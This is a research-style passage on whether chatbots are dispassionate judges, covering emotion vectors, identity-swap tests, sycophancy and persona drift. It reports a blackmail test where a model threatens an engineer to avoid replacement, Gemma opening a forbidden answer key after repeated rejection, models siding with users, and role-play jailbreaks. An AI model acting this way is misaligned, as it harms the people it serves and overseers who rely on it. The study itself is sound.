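Suppose steering shows that a chatbot's "angry" representation adds a year to the sentence it recommends for the driver who hit the cyclist. On the narrow reading, the chatbot fails Firth's condition only if the extra year depends on the victim being Ruth's brother, or on another fact we can state only with a name or a word like "me" or "this". So we need to know whom the emotion is about, as well as its strength and effects.

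### Whose emotion it is and whom it is about

When Ruth is angry with the driver, the anger is Ruth's and it is about the driver. Most of Sofroniew and colleagues' findings concern whose emotion it is.

The model has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's, and neither set is specific to the Assistant or the user. The two sets are nearly at right angles, so a probe for the current speaker's anger would barely register anger in the other speaker. The emotion vectors from stories resemble the current speaker's set more than the other speaker's.

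Another experiment used 16 short texts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence mentions both again. When the later sentence mentioned a person, for example with the word "her" for a calm friend, the reading for that person's emotion rose in the model's later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model can therefore retrieve which person has which emotion.

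None of this shows whom an emotion is about. If Ruth is furious with the driver in one text and with her brother in another, the direction for the present speaker's anger could be equally active in both. Researchers could adapt the experiment by writing that Ruth resents Anna but is fond of Ben, then mentioning them in neutral sentences. If the "resentful" reading rose at Anna's name, even though Anna resents nobody, the model would be linking Ruth's resentment to Anna.

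The directions for the other speaker's emotions come closest to representing an emotion that attaches to a particular individual. Sofroniew and colleagues think these directions also partly represent how the present speaker might react to those emotions. When a user is frightened, for example, they might partly represent the Assistant's concern for that user. But any equally frightened user might arouse the same concern, so this wouldn't make the concern particular to that user.

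The two sets show that the model distinguishes people in a way that matters for Firth's definition, because the word "now" in "the one speaking now" makes the phrase refer to different people at different times. A model that tracks people this way could easily have emotions that depend on who is talking to it, but the experiments don't show that it does.

### Anger about exploiting gamblers

The model's anger at the request to keep young, low-income players spending is a good candidate for a general emotion. The "angry" reading was high as the Assistant listed harms such as taking money from people who could least afford to lose it, and those harms don't depend on who the players are. Sofroniew and colleagues also found the "angry" vector active in transcripts from the model's training as the Assistant refused to design features that would exploit children's brain development, which is the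 same kind of wrong done to different victims.

Still, some of the anger might depend on the Assistant itself having been asked to help. To check, researchers could have the user report that a designer at another company had received the same request, and ask whether the request was acceptable. If the "angry" reading fell sharply, part of the anger would depend on the Assistant being the one asked. Firth's definition makes no exception for justified anger, so that part would still be particular, even if someone defended it on the grounds that people usually mind more when they are asked to take part in a wrong.

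### Warmth towards the user

Warmth towards the user is harder to classify. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activation of the "loving" vector at the end of eight user messages and again just before the reply. Activation rose substantially in every case, even when the user complained that the last answer had wasted their time. In a transcript with a very excited user, the vector was active mainly on the Assistant's words. The warmth therefore seems to be the Assistant's and is presumably about the user.

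There is a good case for calling this warmth general. The Assistant is warm to both Anna and Ben when they write to it, and anyone else who had sent Anna's message would have received the same warmth. Similarly, a nurse who is kind to whichever patient is in the bed is not showing favouritism.

But an emotion can be particular even if it favours no specific person. A judge whose pity fades with distance has no favourites, because anyone might be nearby, but her pity is still particular because it depends on how far people are from her. Pity that depends on whether someone is talking to her is particular for the same reason.

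A defender of the general reading could avoid the egocentric "me" by suggesting that the Assistant is warm to anyone who has asked an assistant for help. That works as long as only one person fits the description. Suppose Anna and Ben quarrel about her broken promise and each asks a different chatbot for advice, so that both fit it. If Anna's chatbot knows that Ben has also asked for help and is still warmer towards Anna, the remaining difference is that Anna is the one talking to that chatbot.

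So the warmth seems to be particular whenever it favours the user over someone else in the same position. This may be harmless, since the nurse can be gentlest with the patient in front of her and still put the patients in the right order for surgery. On the influence reading, the Assistant's warmth breaches Firth's condition only if it can change a verdict. If it does change verdicts, the chatbot may side with Anna when she asks and with Ben when he asks, which would also breach the consistency condition.

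A "jealous" reading would be more worrying than a "loving" one, because jealousy is always about someone in particular. One test message came from a user who said they had stopped talking to most people because the Assistant was the first presence that really listened. For this message, the "loving" and "empathetic" readings were high both before and after post-training, but post-training lowered the "jealous" reading. It therefore seems possible to keep a model warm while reducing an emotion that would be about a particular person if it were the Assistant's own.

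### Desperation about being replaced

Alex's desperation in the blackmail test is the clearest candidate for a particular emotion, because it concerns Alex's own replacement. In one run with the "desperate" vector added, the model reasoned that threatening Kyle was its only chance to survive, and this concern for its own survival can't be stated in the first person without a word like "my".

The readings alone don't prove that the emotion is particular. In one transcript, the "desperate" reading reflected Kyle's desperation, increasing dramatically when Alex read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. Alex might also be just as desperate on behalf of any useful system about to be replaced, which would make the emotion general. Researchers could test this by giving Alex the same emails, deadline and opportunity for blackmail, but having Kyle replace another company's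 system instead of Alex. If the "desperate" reading and the blackmail rate both fell, the desperation would depend on which system was being replaced.

The model cares about Alex, if "cares" is the right word, only because the prompt assigns it the role of Alex. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) shows that a role can easily produce partiality. In its experiment, when prompted to imagine being either the narrator of a moral dilemma or the narrator's opponent, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick tended to shift blame onto the other party.

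Alex's desperation also conflicts with disinterestedness, because a desire to keep running favours Alex because it is Alex. But most moral questions don't concern the model's own future. A model could be dispassionate about Anna's promise but too partial to judge its own shutdown, just as a good magistrate shouldn't hear a case against herself.

These cases may become more common. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that the apparent impartiality of current chatbots may depend on their lack of lasting stakes. A chatbot owns nothing and loses no status whichever policy people choose. An AI agent with a permanent memory, long-term goals and a role in an organisation could become an interested party, for instance when someone asks it how much oversight AI agents need.

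### The identity-swap test

We can test whether an emotion attaches to a particular individual by swapping the individuals and keeping everything else the same. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how the test could work for warmth towards the user.

Researchers collect 200 disputes, each between two people, and randomly label one person A and the other B. They write each dispute once as A would tell it and once as B would, with the same facts in both versions. The model reads each version in a fresh conversation and decides who is in the right.

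Suppose the model favours A in 124 disputes (62%) when A tells the story, but in only 84 (42%) when B does. The net gap is 20 points, or 40 disputes, but more verdicts than that may have changed. If 50 moved in the teller's favour and 10 moved the other way, 60 changed in all, and chance in which disputes were chosen could move the gap by about 7 points either way.

The two versions also differ in wording, which alone might affect the verdict. To measure this effect, the researchers have A tell each story again in different words. If this changes the share of verdicts for A by 4 points, wording could have widened or narrowed the gap by about 4 points, so roughly 16 to 24 points depend on who tells the story.

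This baseline is essential because models change their verdicts for trivial reasons. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made small edits to irrelevant details, such as the weather, in 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that Saim and Jiang used, and 7.5% of verdicts changed. But the four models also gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases when given the same post again. These percentages count changes in every direction, so they aren't directly comparable to a net gap. A good test would report both the rate of change and the net gap.

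So far, the invented results show that the model is partial to the teller, but not that warmth causes this partiality. The researchers therefore repeat the test with the "loving" vector lowered.

| Verdicts for A when A tells it | Verdicts for A when B tells it | Gap | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 50% | 4 points | Warmth caused most of the partiality |
| 58% | 46% | 12 points | Warmth may have caused some of it |
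| 62% | 42% | 20 points | Something else caused it |
| 47% | 57% | −10 points | Lowering "loving" turned the model against the teller |

If the gap fell from 20 points to 4, the model would have failed Firth's condition before the change, because a representation of an emotion made its verdicts depend on who was talking to it. If the gap stayed at 20 points, the model would be just as unfair, but the test would give no evidence that warmth was the cause. A fall to 12 points would be hard to interpret, because with only 200 disputes it could be chance.

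The gap could also close because the steering damaged the model so badly that it answered at random, in which case it would favour A about half the time in both versions. To check for this, the researchers should include some easy disputes, such as one in which A stole B's bicycle, and see whether the steered model still gets them right. They should also try random vectors of the same length. If those closed the gap too, the effect would not be specific to the "loving" vector.

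A more precise version would lower the "loving" vector only where the text mentions the teller. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar when they added emotion vectors only where the model read certain activities. If lowering the vector at mentions of Anna removed the advantage she had as the teller, and lowering it at mentions of Ben didn't, that would be good evidence that the warmth was about her.

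Swapping names is simpler, but names carry information. Replacing Anna with Mohammed changes the person's likely sex and religion as well as their identity. For tests of justice, Neuman suggests using invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, and giving each a stated size, income and level of health. If a model's decisions change only when the groups have familiar names, the change comes from what the model associates with those names. For Firth's condition, it may be enough to swap Anna for Emma, since the two names have similar associations.

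### Partiality towards friends and family

People are less willing to report a crime when a friend or relative committed it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested whether language models show the same pattern. In each prompt, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The crime has one of four levels of severity, and the offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The model then answers one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether the model itself would. Several wordings of each case brought the total to 1,296 prompts, which six models answered three times each.

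All six models favoured reporting more often as the crime became more serious, and less often as the offender became closer to the witness. The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. When the models were asked whether reporting is right, the median share of "yes" answers was above 90% for every model, and closeness made very little difference. When they were asked to predict what people do, the share was much lower and varied widely. The models' own decisions were more similar to their judgements of what is right than to their predictions.

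In a scenario given to one model, o3-mini, the burglar was the witness's best friend. The model answered that reporting him was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. When asked what people do, it predicted that they wouldn't report him, out of loyalty.

This is mildly encouraging, but it is a weak test of dispassion because the burglar is the witness's friend, not the model's. A dispassionate judge may think that friends in general owe each other some loyalty, so even a large effect of closeness on the judgements of rightness wouldn't have shown a particular emotion. The question "Do you report it?" is a closer test because it puts the model in the witness's place, but any loyalty would then belong to the role the model is playing. And when nearly all the answers are "yes", an effect of closeness would be hard to detect.

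### Siding with whoever is asking

A chatbot is most likely to favour its user over other individuals. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues used posts from the same Reddit forum, selecting those whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

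That figure isn't enough to show that the models favoured the user, because a model might just be more forgiving than Reddit. Testing for favouritism also requires giving the models the other person's account of the conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that Cheng's team did this in related work, and that models given opposite accounts of the same conflict affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases.

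In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models. They used 1,000 conflicts in which the community had cleared the original writer, each paired with a version told by the other party. The model had to say whether the teller was at fault, without explaining. They sent the questions through both the developer interface (API) and the ordinary consumer chatbot.

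| Model | Cleared both tellers, API | Cleared both tellers, consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The way people reach a model matters. Klem and Peters suggest that companies may instruct their consumer chatbots to be warm and supportive, but their study can't identify the cause, and DeepSeek went in the opposite direction. Tests of whether a chatbot is dispassionate should be run on the version that people use.

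However, a model that clears each party when that party tells the story doesn't necessarily favour the teller. It may treat the conflict as nobody's fault, or it may be lenient with everyone. A model that cleared 91% of people whatever they had done would clear both parties in about 83% of conflicts, which is almost exactly DeepSeek's figure through the API. To distinguish leniency from favouritism, researchers would also have to ask the model whether the person who isn't the user was at fault.

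Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, avoid this problem by comparing each model with itself. They gave models the user's own account of a dispute and a neutral account in the third person. A case scored 1 if the model blamed the user more in the neutral version, 0 if it blamed the user less, and ½ if there was no difference. The average score is therefore

*S* = ½ + ½ (share blamed more − share blamed less)

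A score of 0.5 means it makes no overall difference whether the user is the one telling the story. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56, which means telling their own story helped users 12 percentage points more often than it hurt them.

This is the best evidence here that a model can judge its user much as it would judge a stranger. It doesn't contradict the results of Klem and Peters, who tested different models, forced them to choose between two labels and had no neutral version for comparison. Isley and colleagues say they tested only one way a user might influence a model.

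They also found that a kind manner can affect the verdict. When they told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, meaning to engage thoughtfully with the user's view even when it disagreed, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. But when the models first answered as usual and then reworded the answer to be more receptive, Claude scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.50, so a chatbot can apparently deliver an unwelcome verdict kindly if it reaches the verdict first.

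Warmth may not have caused the shift, because the instruction may have changed many other things, including how much weight the model gave to the user's reasons. Giving the same instruction while lowering the "loving" vector would help to settle whether warmth was the cause.

### Why a biased verdict need not come from an emotion

A model could favour its user without anything like affection. Someone telling their own story chooses what to include, and a model that believes what it reads will tend to agree with them. A judge who felt nothing about Ruth might side with her for the same reason after hearing only her account of the crash.

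Accepting the user's account of a situation also seems to come from a different stage of training than reassuring the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured both in SmolLM3, a small open model, using Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong. Before the model was trained as an assistant, 92% of its usable answers accepted the writer's framing of the problem, and only 14% validated the writer. After training on example conversations, 62% of its answers validated the writer. In the finished model, the figures were 92% for framing and 53% for validation. Only about a third of the answers from before assistant training were usable, so the starting figures are uncertain. Still, a model that only continues text would be expected to keep the framing it was given, whether or not it represents any warmth towards the writer.

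The style of a story also affects the verdict. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote their posts in the third person, 27.3% of the models' verdicts changed. But 21.3% changed when they kept the first person and removed only the forum's style and slang, so most of the instability seems to have little to do with whether the person being judged is the one asking. Users also don't always gain by defending themselves, since adding a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models slightly more likely to blame the writer.

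An emotion can also bias a verdict without being about either party. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added unrelated text to similar disputes. Negative text changed the probability that GPT-4.1 would find the writer not at fault by about 12 percentage points on average, while neutral text changed it by less than 3. If Anna's version of a quarrel mentioned an unrelated funeral and Ben's didn't, that mention might explain the difference between the verdicts.

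The opposite mistake is to take a fair result as proof that the model has no emotion towards a particular individual. Suppose a model's warmth makes it favour the user by 10 points, while its training to resist flattery makes it harder on the user by 10 points. The identity-swap test would find no gap. If lowering "loving" then made the model favour the other party, that would show that warmth had been affecting its verdicts. The model would resemble the magistrate who loathes a defendant but sentences him fairly.

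## Testing whether the affect holds steady when the conversation changes

The identity-swap test starts each case in a fresh conversation. A chatbot that passes could still fail after an hour of insults or when the user is crying. Firth's condition describes a lasting trait, because his ideal observer is incapable of particular emotions rather than just free of them in one case. Researchers therefore have to repeat the test in different kinds of conversation, since a model's *affect* (its emotions and moods in the functional sense) may vary a great deal between them.

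### What to vary and what to hold fixed

The test can vary the topic, the user's tone, the model's role, the length of the conversation and how often the model has failed. The moral case, the final question, the model version and the developer's instructions should stay the same. Otherwise a change in the verdict might come from a change in the case.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used a good design for this in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. They compared conversations meant to frustrate a model with control conversations that had the same task and number of turns but lacked the frustrating element. Every conversation ended with the same neutral message.

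Researchers could test for dispassion by adding an identity swap to this design. Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot seven times that its answers about an insurance form are wrong, then asks what sentence the driver deserves. In the control conversation, she sends seven neutral messages instead. The researchers run each conversation twice, once with Ruth's brother as the victim and once with a cyclist she has never met. Suppose the model recommends 24 months in both control conversations. If the rejections raise both sentences to 30 months, the model has something like a bad mood, which breaches Firth's consistency condition but not dispassion. If they lower the sentence to 18 months only when the victim is Ruth's brother, the model may have something like a grudge against her.

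No study seems to have run this combination. The existing experiments show how much a model's affect changes, but not whether it shifts for or against anyone in particular.

### Whether an emotion outlasts the passage

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the words the model is about to produce. In the conversation about exploiting gamblers, the "angry" reading had fallen substantially by the time the Assistant asked whether it could help with something else. A person who has just had terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

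Sofroniew and colleagues also used the classifier that could often detect hidden emotions to look for a lasting state, a signal present at every token whether or not the emotion mattered at that moment. When a character had an emotion but was discussing a neutral topic, the classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% of cases, well above chance. But it failed on ordinary documents, so they concluded that a lasting state, if there is one, either has a more complicated form than a single direction or exists only implicitly in what the model stores about earlier tokens.

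The attention mechanism makes the second possibility plausible. For every token, the model stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses to retrieve information when processing later tokens. In one experiment, a user said that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in the later layers still differed between the two versions while the model read about the party, and just before the reply the "happy" reading was much higher in the good version.

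*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) provides evidence that stored emotion can affect choices. The researchers steered models towards pleasant or unpleasant emotion only while the models reprocessed a passage to build this store. The text was the same in each condition, but the models' later choices shifted in the direction of the steering. In ordinary use, the store depends on the text so far, so it could differ between conversations with different openings but not between identical ones.

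A model can therefore hold something like a grudge by retrieving Ruth's insults when it reaches the verdict, without being resentful throughout the conversation. So a low "resentful" reading halfway through is weak evidence that the model will judge her fairly at the end. Her insults would stop affecting the model once she opened a new conversation, unless the software kept a memory of the old one.

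### Distress after repeated failure

Repeatedly telling a model that it is wrong produces the largest changes in affect. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and rejected their answers over several turns. The rejections were neutral, aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion.

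Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 at the start to 5.5 by the eighth turn. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. In one reply, Gemma wrote "I give up. Seriously." and then became incoherent. On ordinary user requests, no model reached a score of 5 before the third turn, so a test that stopped after one or two questions would have found no scores that high.

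Jhaveri and colleagues used matched controls to confirm that rejection caused the rise in Gemma's frustration. After four rejections of ordinary requests, its frustration averaged 4.58, compared with 0.33 in the control conversations. Frustration rose in all 12 scenarios. A conversation with a user in crisis raised it by only 0.58 points.

Rejection changed Gemma's conduct as well as its tone. After seven rejections, Gemma misbehaved in 65% of cases, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening an answer key it had been told not to read. Probe readings for frustration and desperation predicted this misbehaviour, but the frustration visible in the replies did not. Steering Gemma towards desperation didn't reproduce the increase, though the researchers used only weak steering. Rejection also didn't make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors,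 so frustration may have changed its conduct without affecting its judgement in general.

How quickly a model recovers is less clear. In Jhaveri's experiment, Gemma's visible frustration fell almost to zero when the user sent a neutral message. But Soligo and colleagues cut off extremely frustrated replies shortly before the end, had models continue them, and found that no model recovered consistently. These results are compatible if models recover more easily when they receive a new message than in the middle of a reply. That suggests putting a moral question in a new message, preferably in a new conversation.

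Finetuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can make a model much steadier. Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs of replies to the number puzzles to train Gemma to prefer calm replies to frustrated ones. Across all their tests, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to other topics and tones, and measurements inside the model suggested that the training had reduced the emotion as well as its expression. Training Gemma only to imitate calm replies didn't work. When the successfully trained model had to continue an extremely frustrated reply, it still scored 5 or more in 38% of cases.

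A model that writes calmly then has its own calm replies in the conversation, which could keep it calm later. To separate this effect from a change in the model itself, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the original Gemma and several finetuned versions the same conversations, including the original's frustrated replies. The finetuned versions still had lower frustration readings and misbehaved less. Most of them also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, so the training seems to have improved their behavior in general, not specifically their ability to cope with rejection.

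### What questionnaires can measure

Asking a model how it feels would be much easier. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire designed for people, with 20 statements such as "I am tense". Scores range from 20 to 80, and 45 or more counts as high anxiety in a person.

| What GPT-4 read before each statement | Average score |
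|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.8 |
| A traumatic story | 67.8 |
| A traumatic story, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

The average in the second row covers five stories, with scores from 61.6 for a traffic accident to 77.2 for a military trauma. Neutral text raised the score less than any of the stories did. The experiment shows that distressing text can strongly change how a model describes itself, but not that the change lasts, because the researchers presented each statement separately and repeated the story before each one. They tested a version of GPT-4 between November 2023 and March 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

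The stories were in the first person, so a model that answered "very much so" to "I am tense" may have been continuing in the narrator's voice. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two general reasons to discount such answers. Models learn from text full of people describing their feelings, and the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it.

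In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models and compared the models' self-ratings with readings from probes trained to detect wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After every turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9 but kept the question out of the conversation history. Over the ten turns, self-ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe readings fell.

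The question changed the state it was meant to measure, moving the readings about three standard deviations from where the user's actual next message would have left them. A question about the length of the last reply moved them just as far. Where ratings and readings agreed at all, readings taken before the question explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with nearly 14% for readings taken after it.

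Steering along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings carried some information. But a rating matched its own probe better than it matched the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. The models' ratings of themselves were also closely related to their ratings of the user. A questionnaire can therefore measure how a conversation changes a model's description of itself, but it is a poor guide to the model's state before the question, or even to which emotion is involved.

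A more basic problem for testing Firth's condition is that "I am tense" doesn't identify who the tension is about. Even a perfectly accurate anxiety score couldn't distinguish a model that is anxious about injured cyclists in general from one that is anxious about Ruth's brother.

### Drift away from the Assistant

A conversation can also change which character is answering. *The Assistant Axis* reports on 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with three models. The models stayed close to the Assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that moved them furthest included emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own workings, and requests to write in a particular voice.

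People seeking moral advice often ask who was right in a quarrel while they are upset about it, so a test that uses short, neutral descriptions could miss the conversations in which the model is least like the Assistant.

The drift seems to depend mostly on the latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the reply was, but only 10% of the variation in how much this had changed since the previous reply. So the persona may be about as local as the emotion vectors, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

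The research builds on Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on *persona vectors*, which are directions that correspond to character traits. *The Assistant Axis* explains that post-training can push a model along these directions, often in unexpected ways. A persona vector may be more useful than an emotion vector for studying a lasting disposition, but it also does not identify whom the disposition concerns.

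Distance from the Assistant isn't a measure of partiality either. An angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but a model that had played the demon was more likely to answer a harmful request in the next turn. To find out whether drift affects a verdict, researchers could prevent the drift and repeat the identity-swap test. *The Assistant Axis* describes a suitable method, called activation capping. If *h* is the model's activation, *v* the Assistant direction and *τ* the lowest projection allowed, the method replaces *h* with

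*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

If the projection is 2 and the minimum is 5, capping adds 3 units of the Assistant direction. If the projection is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful replies to requests that used role-play to get around the model's safeguards by nearly 60%, without making the model less capable on standard tests. If capping also removed an advantage that users had in moral disputes when they were upset, the drift would probably explain that advantage.

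Models respond differently to a user's tone. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) compared replies to patients with a bulging blood vessel in the brain. Some feared that it would burst, and others feared the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85% of replies to the first group and 40% of replies to the second. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 28% and 48%, and GPT-5.4 showed almost no empathy to either group. Because this warmth depends on what the patient fears, it is a general emotion if it is an emotion at all.

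### What "incapable of an emotion" could mean

If Firth's observer is incapable of jealousy, no situation would make it jealous. The equivalent for a language model is hard to specify.

Dispassion can't mean that the model has no representation of jealousy, since Firth allows a judge to understand other people's emotions. It also shouldn't mean that no intervention, such as steering, could make jealousy affect a verdict. A surgeon might be able to make even a fair magistrate hate a defendant by stimulating her brain, but that wouldn't show that she was partial.

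A more useful definition concerns how easily the emotion appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) measures how much of a small set of added weights researchers must train to bring out a behaviour. In Gemma, training 15% to 25% of them produced as much distress as training them all. In Qwen and OLMo, two open models that don't normally express distress, training 25% produced less than training them all. Distress is therefore much easier to bring out in Gemma, but it would be too strong to call the other two models incapable of it.

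Soligo and colleagues found that before post-training, the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models all expressed distress at similar rates. On ordinary text questions, OLMo did so most often, with 14% of its continuations scoring 5 or more, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Post-training then increased the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo, though OLMo seems to have kept the ability to express distress.

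For a model in use, "incapable" could reasonably mean that no ordinary conversation produces a particular emotion that changes the model's verdict. Testing can support this claim but can't prove it. If researchers try 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty. At a million such conversations a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures daily.

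### Why a subdued persona is not thereby dispassionate

Post-training can also change a model's affect in every conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues took emotion readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before the Assistant's reply, and compared the readings from before and after post-training. Readings for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" went up, and readings for "playful", "exuberant", "spiteful", "enthusiastic" and "obstinate" went down. Overall, the readings shifted towards less pleasant and less intense emotions.

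Post-training shifted the model's emotion representations in similar ways on neutral and emotionally challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of shifts across emotions. It also changed the model's replies. When a user called the model basically perfect, the version from before post-training replied that it was flattered, while the finished model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

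A shift that is the same for everyone leaves any favouritism unchanged, so this quieter character may be no more dispassionate as a judge. Suppose the "loving" reading is 7 when the model considers Anna and 4 when it considers Ben, who is in the same position. If post-training lowers both readings by 3, they become 4 and 1, and the difference is still 3. The correlation of 0.90 compares types of prompt, and the experiment didn't compare individuals.

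Some of the changes could reduce partiality, because spite usually has a target and a less spiteful model may also be less inclined to hold a grudge. Other changes could increase it. When a user asked how the model felt about Anthropic withdrawing it from service, "brooding" became strongly active only after post-training, and the finished model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". That gloom would be a particular emotion, like Alex's desperation about being replaced, if it concerned only the model's own withdrawal.

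A cheerful persona wouldn't solve the problem either. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Gemma towards a joyful character, which reduced its frustration under rejection by about 2 points, but the share of planted errors it caught fell from 41% to 25%. So a judge who is less upset by being wrong may also be less likely to notice a mistake.

### One reply, one persona or the whole model

Whether a model passes also depends on what we are judging. Suppose researchers run the identity-swap test in four kinds of conversation and measure how many percentage points a party gains by being the user. The figures are invented.

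| Conversation | Advantage to the user |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0 points |
| After a long coding session | 0 points |
| After the user describes their distress | 12 points |
| After the user asks the model to play their loyal best friend | 45 points |

If we judge *one reply*, we ask only whether it would have been different if the identities were swapped. This matters most to Ben if Anna's chatbot has just blamed him. The model would probably pass in a fresh conversation. But we can infer almost nothing about the next reply from that, so passing can't establish the lasting trait that Firth had in mind.

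Judging *the whole model* across every framing seems too strict, because the model then fails on the last row, as almost any capable model would. We don't call a magistrate partial for playing a jealous wife in an amateur theatre group, as long as she drops the role in court.

Judging *one persona*, the Assistant, comes closer to answering what people want to know when they ask a chatbot for a moral opinion. Replies given as the loyal friend no longer count, because the user asked for that role. Conversations with a distressed user are harder to classify, because the model may have drifted away from the Assistant by the time it answers. They should still count, since the user never asked for a different character. If we excluded every conversation in which the model drifted, the Assistant could pass just because we had stopped attributing its worst replies to it.

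An average over all the Assistant's conversations could still hide the problem. If one user in twenty describes their distress and gains a 12-point advantage in a dispute, while the other nineteen gain none, the average advantage is 0.6 points. That looks negligible, but the person in dispute with the distressed user still faces the full 12 points.
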